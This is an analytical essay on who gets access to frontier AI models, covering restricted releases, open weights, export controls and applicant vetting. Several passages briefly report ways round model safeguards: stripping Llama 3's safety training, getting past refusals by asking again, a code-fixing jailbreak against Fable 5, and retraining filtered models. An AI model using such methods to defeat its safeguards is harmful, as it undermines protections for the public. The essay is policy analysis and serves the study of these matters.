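Some checks need information rather than access to a model. Garrity (2026) audited Glasswing from public records and, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only two duplicates in the ledger in September. By November there were more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had found many repeated reports and lowered three of its totals. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered them. Some faults are visible only from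 inside, like those METR's David Rein found in Anthropic's monitoring systems. General access is most useful for finding faults that appear only when many different people try many different things.

### Learning to live with AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing what the models can do or who has them. It distinguishes avoidance, defence and remedy, using the example of criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Hiding employees' contact details makes the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). Requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files makes it less likely to succeed (defence). Planting false documents among the real ones makes a successful theft less damaging (remedy). In the misuse calculation, these measures would respectively lower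 the share of users who attempt an attack, its chance of success, and the harm it does.

This is mainly an argument that adaptation makes the risks of wider access tolerable. The claim that access makes people adapt needs separate evidence. A clerk who has cloned her own voice will plausibly be slower to trust a phone call from her boss. One Glasswing bank also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after an attacker had broken into a customer's email and made fake calls. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that deliberate effort usually helps people adapt. British pedestrians became safer partly because they learned to be careful around cars, but also because of speed limits and road-safety campaigns.

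In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk and that it is a mistake to build policy around keeping AI in few hands. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the kinds of measures they favour, including protecting democratic institutions and building the technical and policy skills that defences require. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

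Bernardi and colleagues also expect restrictions to become less workable as more people can build strong models, but they want adaptation to complement restrictions. The PHP episode fits their view better, because a temporary restriction aided resilience. Several layers of defence held, including Cloudflare's filters, precautionary shutdowns and the patch itself. They were ready in time partly because a small group had kept the flaws secret for ten weeks, although the secret leaked at the end.

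Downes, summarising the follow-up essay, highlights the objection that resilience needs investment from many more actors than restriction does. A government can order five AI companies to limit a model far more easily than it can get 50,000 clinics to replace their software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest, and warn that harsher restrictions may follow if they don't. The argument for wide access therefore seems to depend on spending that mostly hasn't happened yet.

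### Would sharing slow the race?

The remaining argument is that developers cut corners on safety because they fear a rival winning, and would fear it less if they expected to share in the result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) supports this with a mathematical model in which teams take fewer risks when they mind another team's success less.

In a simple example, two equally matched teams are racing for a prize worth 100. If one team skimps on safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, but it adds a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the loser gets nothing anyway, being careful is worth 50 on average and skimping is worth 63, so the team skimps. If the loser gets 60, being careful is worth 80 and skimping is worth 79.2, so being careful is slightly better. The loser's share has to exceed about 57 before being careful is the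 better choice, and a few free accounts would be worth far less than that.

The loser must also trust the winner to keep sharing, since access to a hosted model can be cut off. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country that wants AI for its army is unlikely to rely on a rival's permission. Sharing a model could also speed up the race if the recipients use it to improve their own models.

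Nuclear power is probably the closest historical test. From the 1950s the United States and its allies shared civilian reactors with other countries, partly hoping that fewer of them would build bombs. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Many other countries accepted the technology and never built a weapon, but inspections, treaties and American military protection also held them back, so it is hard to know how much the sharing contributed.

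## Does releasing model weights deliver equal access?

A country or company that downloads a model's weights does not have to trust the developer to keep sharing them. When the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, every customer lost both models at once. People running open weights on their own machines could have kept working. Supporters often present open weights as the fullest form of equal access mainly because of this independence.

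### What a download equalises

Open weights give people equal permission to obtain a model, since a student and a bank can download the same file without approval. They also give users privacy and protect them from having the model changed or withdrawn. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that some safety research is possible only with the weights. However, the licence may restrict users' rights to modify or redistribute the model, as Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

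Releasing a model's weights does not equalise computing power, skill or support. Somebody has to install the model, connect it to other software, keep intruders out and work out why it has stopped responding. Customers of a hosted service pay the developer to do this. Most people will therefore benefit from open weights only indirectly, when a local company hosts the model cheaply or builds something on it. They will then depend on that company.

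### What it costs to run GLM-5.4

Z.AI's 750-billion-weight GLM-5.4 needs about twelve Nvidia H100 chips to run. Data centres usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so a user would need two servers, or sixteen chips. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, this costs $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year, even if the chips sit idle at night.

A hospital that summarises 1,000 consultations a day would pay $22.50 a day at the early-2025 prices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running GLM-5.4 on rented chips would cost it 43 times as much, and it would break even only at around 43,000 consultations a day, a volume that a national health service might reach but a single hospital won't. The hospital would also need someone to look after the system, and a technician on $100,000 a year costs $274 a day, which alone is twelve times the Claude bill.

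Open weights save users money mainly by making hosted services cheaper. AISI compared the cost of a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, it cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open models, it cost an estimated $46 with the older GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither got as far as Opus 4.6.

The hospital could also run a smaller model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, fits on one H100 ($60 a day) or, in compressed form, on a good desktop computer. It scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, and the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. The smaller model may be good enough to summarise consultations, but a user who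 needs both independence and high quality has to pay for the hardware to run a larger one.

### How far behind are open models?

Even someone with unlimited hardware can't download the best models, because the leading developers don't release the weights. The table gives estimates of the resulting frontier gap from AISI and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

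| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same period, stricter test | General | 6 months |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

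For its four-month estimate, Epoch combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models because Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in as few as 5% of the samples. If the open model must have a higher score, the estimate rises to six months.

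Individual scores also suggest that four months is too low. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5 (150), which was then over eight months old. It scored below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. On average, the best open model was 8 points behind, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

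The true gap may be larger than any of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also says that testers often use open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is. Six months seems a reasonable central guess for 2026, with a longer lag on long tasks.

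### Reports of a widening gap

In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow from between three and six months to about nine if obstacles to distillation slowed Chinese developers further. Nobody had yet measured a nine-month gap. The article cites an Epoch finding of six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, but the Epoch figure of that size appears to cover only hacking. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its index, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

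The reported delays are better evidence. Unnamed people told The Business Times that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could be delayed until the middle of 2027, about a year after K3, if the new US rule cuts off the foreign chips that Moonshot rents.

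Both causes could matter a lot. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that covers AI risk, reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, although researchers would expect a 13-month lag from the difference in computing power alone. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. If that is right, blocking distillation completely would push the lag towards a year even without new chip rules. The estimate is contested, and Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

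Less frequent open releases widen the average gap between open models and the frontier, even if each new model is as good as expected. Suppose an open model is four months behind at release and the frontier advances steadily. If its successor arrives six months later, the lag grows to ten months before falling back, and averages seven. If the successor takes twelve months, the lag reaches sixteen months and averages ten. Other developers can shorten these waits by releasing open models in between.

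### How long can a restriction protect anyone?

The case for restricting a closed model is weaker when an equally good open model will soon be available. Suppose that making the closed model public would add twelve successful attacks a year. If attackers can download the open model after four months, the restriction prevents four attacks, and if they must wait nine months, it prevents nine. Once the open model is out, the restriction no longer helps, because attackers can use that model with no company watching them. The restriction also keeps honest users from having the tool during those months, even though criminals will eventually get an equivalent.

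A four-month head start can still help if defenders use it. This supports restrictions that expire around the time the first comparable open model appears, but it is a weak argument for keeping a model from the public indefinitely.

Withholding a model from the public may also lengthen the gap before open equivalents appear, because developers can't distil a model they can't query. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap may therefore be longer than four months for the most dangerous abilities.

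### A release that nobody can recall

Because developers can't recall published weights, a dangerous ability that their tests miss can do much more harm than it would in a hosted model. Suppose someone discovers such an ability a month after release. The developer of a hosted model can stop its misuse at that point. With open weights, misuse can continue until society has built defences, perhaps for two years, so the period of exposure is 24 times as long. Other people can also add abilities after release, by training the model further or giving it better tools, and tests on the day of release can't measure those.

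The safeguards built into the weights are weak. Dmitrii Volkov showed in *Badllama 3* (2024) that he could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. Attackers may not need to remove it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped its testers develop attacks without refusing.

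Supporters reply that defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face also employs many AI engineers, so it isn't a typical defender.

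The risk is hard to separate from the benefit because nobody can take back published weights, so a hospital and a criminal can both keep the model forever. A developer can reduce the risk by offering a model only as a hosted service for its first six months, then publishing the weights if nothing alarming turns up. Users would then have a version they could keep, but it would be six months further behind the frontier.

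### Can developers make open models safer?

If anyone can undo a model's training to refuse, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, which another model then checked. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

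The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models and did about as well on everything else. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as earlier defences had. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool and the right documents could get around the filter.

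Later tests give mixed results. Black and colleagues (2025) examined Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. After further training on sequences from 110 human viruses, the model became better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen and recovered a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity. Genetic databases are public, so an attacker could easily obtain the missing data.

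Filtering may help with biological dangers but do little about hacking. A chatbot without detailed knowledge of virology can still satisfy nearly all its users. But hacking skill comes largely from ordinary programming knowledge, and a model without that would be useless to many of the people who want open weights. GLM-5.4 is also more than a hundred times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much larger model might infer some of what the filter removed.

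Developers can also test a model before release by training it to be dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, a closed model the company already sold, and at most slightly better at biology than other open models, so OpenAI released the original weights. This test is much more realistic than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But if every developer compares its model only with existing open models, each release can seem to add little danger while the total keeps growing.

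### The Open Weights letter and its critics

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restricting open models. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories and stood to gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google have since signed, but Anthropic has not.

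The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. It says open weights also force developers to compete and keep customers from getting locked in to one supplier. It acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that closed models create single points of failure. It also asks policymakers to expand access to computing and not to restrict legitimate distillation.

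The letter's best argument is about competition, and the prices AISI found support it. Its argument about safety is incomplete, because the letter doesn't say whether any ability would be too dangerous to publish. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing, so they profit whichever model people run.

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) objects that publishing weights does not change ownership. The public gets a corporate product but no say over the data, the data centres or the working conditions of the people who label and moderate the training material. The article also criticises the letter for using the reputation of open source. By the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system must include its full training code and detailed information about its training data, which most open-weight releases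 leave out. Large organisations also have the specialists and private records to get the most from an open model, and some may use it for surveillance.

Most of this is right, and it shows that open weights spread the use and development of AI far more than its profits or governance. But a council that can move its model from one host to another has real bargaining power, even if it owns none of the machines. Truthout also repeats the objection that nobody can recall a released model. Public ownership would not change that, because copies of a dangerous model would be just as permanent if a democratically run laboratory had published it.

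### China's draft export controls

Nearly all current open models come from Chinese companies, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Users can keep the weights they have downloaded, but they have no right to the next version. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The discussions covered open as well as closed models, but any limits might apply only to future models.

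In a speech that same month, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating this as a final decision, because Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not settled how to balance openness with security and control.

A draft rule of 16 October would let the Chinese government choose which advanced models can have their weights exported. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it would require an export licence for the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed the size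 threshold. GLM-5.4 is well below the size threshold, and the planned GLM-5.5 is above it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, limited to models trained on "important data", which would exempt some of these models.

The exceptions may matter more than the thresholds. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, and it offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. If officials grant the licences freely, little will change. If they become stricter, foreigners will still be able to use the best Chinese models, but only through apps and websites that the provider or Beijing can cut off. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

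If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a six-month lag would grow to eighteen months within a year unless others took their place. Others have begun to do so among small models. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as the Chinese model Qwen 3.8-27B. But the strongest open model is still Chinese, and American companies with better models have so far not released the weights.

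## Who decides who may use the strongest models?

The companies with the best models have kept the weights private, so they can choose who uses those models and on what terms. For years they mostly sold their best public model to anyone in a country they served. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a strong model that ordinary customers could not buy, and several other restricted releases followed that year.

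### The first restricted releases

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people and the company still lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous output. Anthropic instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing. It chose the first members itself, selecting eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

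Anthropic gave a clearer criterion when it added about 150 organisations in June. Each new partner had to meet its security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure is a sensible way to find the users who could do the most good with the model, but a small hospital could never reach it, however careful its staff were.

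OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff on secure systems. At first only business customers in the United States could qualify. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The article also notes researchers' fears that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

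OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, asks for a named person accountable for safety, a process for reporting misconduct and a check of the applicant's government ID. A rejected organisation "may be eligible for future access", but the form offers no appeal. A university biologist with four students usually lacks the kind of compliance department that large drug companies can use to meet such conditions. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan that OpenAI now has for academic laboratories at US universities. In September, OpenAI also opened the main programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

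### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the members of Project Glasswing.

Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in the classifiers that check each request. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or attempted distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards on hacking. It also planned a third combination for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the hacking safeguards on.

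In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the older model, Opus 4.8, so for most people the public version was as good as the restricted one. But the switches affected some users much more than others. Anthropic had set the biology classifier so cautiously that it caught most biology requests, so a biology teacher would have used Opus 4.8 for much of her work, while a novelist might never have noticed the classifier. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the older model.

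Later versions follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. Approval to use a model without its safeguards can also matter more than access to the newest model. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the ordinary Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

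Similarly, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its ordinary models for biological work.

A supporter of equal access should generally prefer this arrangement to the one in April, when people outside the programme had no access. A refused applicant now keeps nearly all of the model's general abilities, so refusal matters less. But the arrangement depends on accurate classifiers, because the public version is dangerous if they let attackers through, and whole professions get a weaker model if they catch too many harmless requests.

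### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would disable both models for all customers because it had no other way to comply immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter, but the government did not publish it.

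Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which pass on requests from staff and contractors. A German engineer might have used Fable through her American employer's sales software without knowing it.

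Anthropic and the government disagreed about what had gone wrong. Anthropic said officials had described a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's version, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

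Outsiders could not check either version, because nobody had published the evidence. But neither version explains a ban on foreigners well. If the jailbreak was dangerous, it would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and if it was trivial, there was no reason to cut anyone off. Officials may have worried most about foreign intelligence services and used the legal tool they had. Even so, the order treated a researcher in London as a threat equal to a hostile spy, a complaint made in The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026).

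In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 started to return the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had obtained promises from Anthropic to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him explaining that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

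Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement slightly inconvenienced every customer. Anthropic reports that Commerce's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the shutdown looks excessive, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious weakness.

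### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

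Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, and to every company incorporated outside the US. The order didn't explain how a military intelligence service could use the models.

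The main legal question is whether a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count, but a customer never receives the weights or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover.

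Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of slow and difficult extraction should not count for models, because it doesn't count for ordinary software. A skilled person can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations still exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The argument is good, but the comparison isn't perfect. Chinese developers already seem to gain a good deal from distillation, so Commerce could say the danger is more than theoretical.

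Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible and suggests another legal basis for it. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes a model's answer if it helps someone build a hacking tool. This would justify blocking particular answers, but the letter targeted the models themselves. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. The bill suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use.

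Sanctions law reaches further in some ways, since the Treasury already bars providing certain cloud services to Russia. But it has an exception for "informational materials", which a company called Legion Legaltech cited when it sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later without settling whether using a model counts as an export.

The government's legal case was therefore strongest for barring foreign employees from handling the weights, which it could probably do. But this was also the part of the order that made the least practical sense, because, as Rozenshtein points out, some of those employees may have been the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

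### From invitations to applications

Also in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported. Officials were now approving individual buyers of a commercial product, whereas the June order had excluded a whole class of people.

By September, Anthropic was routinely releasing models in two versions. It put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra that month and promised it to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Business Today reported that Google also restricted early access to Gemini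 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has the most detailed rules so far. Since 6 October it has had three levels of access for security work, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving to the highest.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
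| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, description of the work, account security | Also a record of security work and background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems, and proof that the level below isn't enough |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

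These rules are much fairer than the selection in April, because applicants Anthropic doesn't know can read them and apply. A small testing firm with no public reputation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. An applicant who requests a high level but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. Anthropic decides on Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but the rules don't specify whether officials can veto an applicant. Biologists apply through a separate programme.

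### How many honest people does a check turn away?

Suppose a million people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. If the company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the others, it stops 90 malicious applicants, lets ten through, and turns away 19,998 legitimate ones.

An applicant who fails the check is about 45 times as likely to be malicious as the average applicant. But that raises the chance only from one in 10,000 to about one in 223, so nearly everyone the company refuses has done nothing wrong and doesn't intend to.

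If the model would have added one percentage point to each attacker's chance of success, stopping 90 attackers prevents an average of 0.9 successful attacks a year. If each legitimate applicant who is refused loses $500 a year, the refusals cost about $10 million a year. They are then worthwhile only if the average attack would do more than about $11 million of damage. An attack on a power grid could easily do that much, but most thefts from small businesses would not.

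The number of honest people refused depends heavily on how many need to apply. The table shows results for the same check and the same 100 attackers, but with fewer honest applicants.

| Applicants | Attackers stopped | Legitimate applicants refused | Legitimate refusals for each attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 222 |
| 50,000 | 90 | 998 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 18 | 0.2 |

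Giving one model different safeguards for different users reduces the number of people wrongly refused, which is a strong argument for doing it. If 95% of a million people can do all their work with the public version, only the other 50,000 have to apply, and the company wrongly refuses 998 people instead of the 19,998 it would refuse if everyone had to apply. Those 998 can still use the public version. Checking everyone who wants any access to the model would be much harder to defend, because the people wrongly refused couldn't use it at all.

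A right to apply again changes these numbers. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days. If the outcomes of attempts were independent and everyone refused applied once more, the number of honest people left out would fall from 19,998 to about 400, while the number of attackers admitted would rise from ten to 19. After seven attempts, about 52 of the 100 attackers would have been admitted. Real attempts aren't independent, because a forged certificate will probably fail again for the same reason, and an honest person who lacks the right document will also fail again.

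The 90% and 2% are invented, and companies will find it hard to measure the true rates. They can count refusals but rarely learn which refused applicants were honest. An attacker they approve by mistake looks like a good customer until someone catches her. Outside testers could partly solve this by sending in fictitious applications, some suspicious and some merely unusual, and publishing the results.

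### Nationality, employer, profession and ability to pay

A selection rule can be unfair because it judges people by something they can't change, or because it refuses many honest people for every attacker it stops. A rule based on nationality has both problems. Suppose half of the million applicants are foreign and, implausibly, so are all 100 attackers. A ban on foreigners would stop every attacker but turn away 499,900 legitimate applicants, or about 5,000 for each attacker stopped, compared with 222 under the individual check.

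The best argument for deciding access by nationality is that a government can prosecute misuse at home more easily than misuse abroad, but this supports deciding by location instead. American police can arrest a Canadian student in Boston but may never reach an American citizen who has moved to a country without an extradition treaty. A narrower rule against people who work for particular foreign militaries or intelligence services would be much easier to justify. The provision cited in the June letter was closer to such a rule than the order was.

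An applicant's employer probably gives Anthropic better evidence of whether someone would notice misuse than of whether the applicant will attempt it. A company can keep logs and dismiss staff who misuse the model, and it can lose its own access if it doesn't. Approved staff can still start misusing the model, and outsiders can take over their accounts, which is why the rules for Red Team Access cap the number of users and require background checks and company-controlled devices.

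Choosing users by employer also gives approved firms an advantage over their rivals. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named, and two of the others, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Axios suggests that approved companies could build products their competitors can't match. To that extent, access is a positional good, worth more when rivals lack it, and the company that grants it affects who wins in other markets.

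Profession seems to me the best of the four when the evidence is a record of work. Someone credited with finding a software flaw has shown that she needs the restricted abilities and that she once reported a discovery instead of selling it. Job titles show much less. But skilled people can do more harm with a good model than novices can, particularly in biology. Requiring a professional record also leaves out people who are still learning. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting individuals apply for Defense Access, but a self-taught tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access, whatever she has found.

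Ability to pay predicts almost nothing about malice, since a criminal who expects to extort a million dollars can afford a subscription. Payment leaves a record that may help to identify an account's owner, but companies can check identity directly. Price still affects access considerably. The Cyber Verification Program excludes free accounts. A security scan that used 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would have cost $375 at the list price of Mythos Preview, compared with $120 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic committed up to $100 million of free credits for Mythos Preview, which presumably helped volunteers more than large companies such as Apple.

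How people behave once they have access is probably more informative than any of these. A company can start a new user with modest permissions, watch for suspicious patterns and extend access later. To support this kind of monitoring, Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of records on how people use its Mythos models. This reduces users' privacy, which matters especially to hospitals, lawyers and anyone investigating the company.

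### Companies, governments or an independent body?

A company knows its own model best, can change a classifier within hours, and has good reason to avoid a scandal. But it also sells the product it is rationing. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI limit dangerous abilities while still making money from them, at a time when both were considering a stock-market listing. The companies may find it hard to refuse a large customer.

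Amazon's position shows how these interests can overlap. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and its cloud division was a launch partner of Project Glasswing. It was also reportedly the company that demonstrated the jailbreak behind the June order. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted improperly in any of these roles, but a rival that failed to get access might reasonably wish someone else had made the decision.

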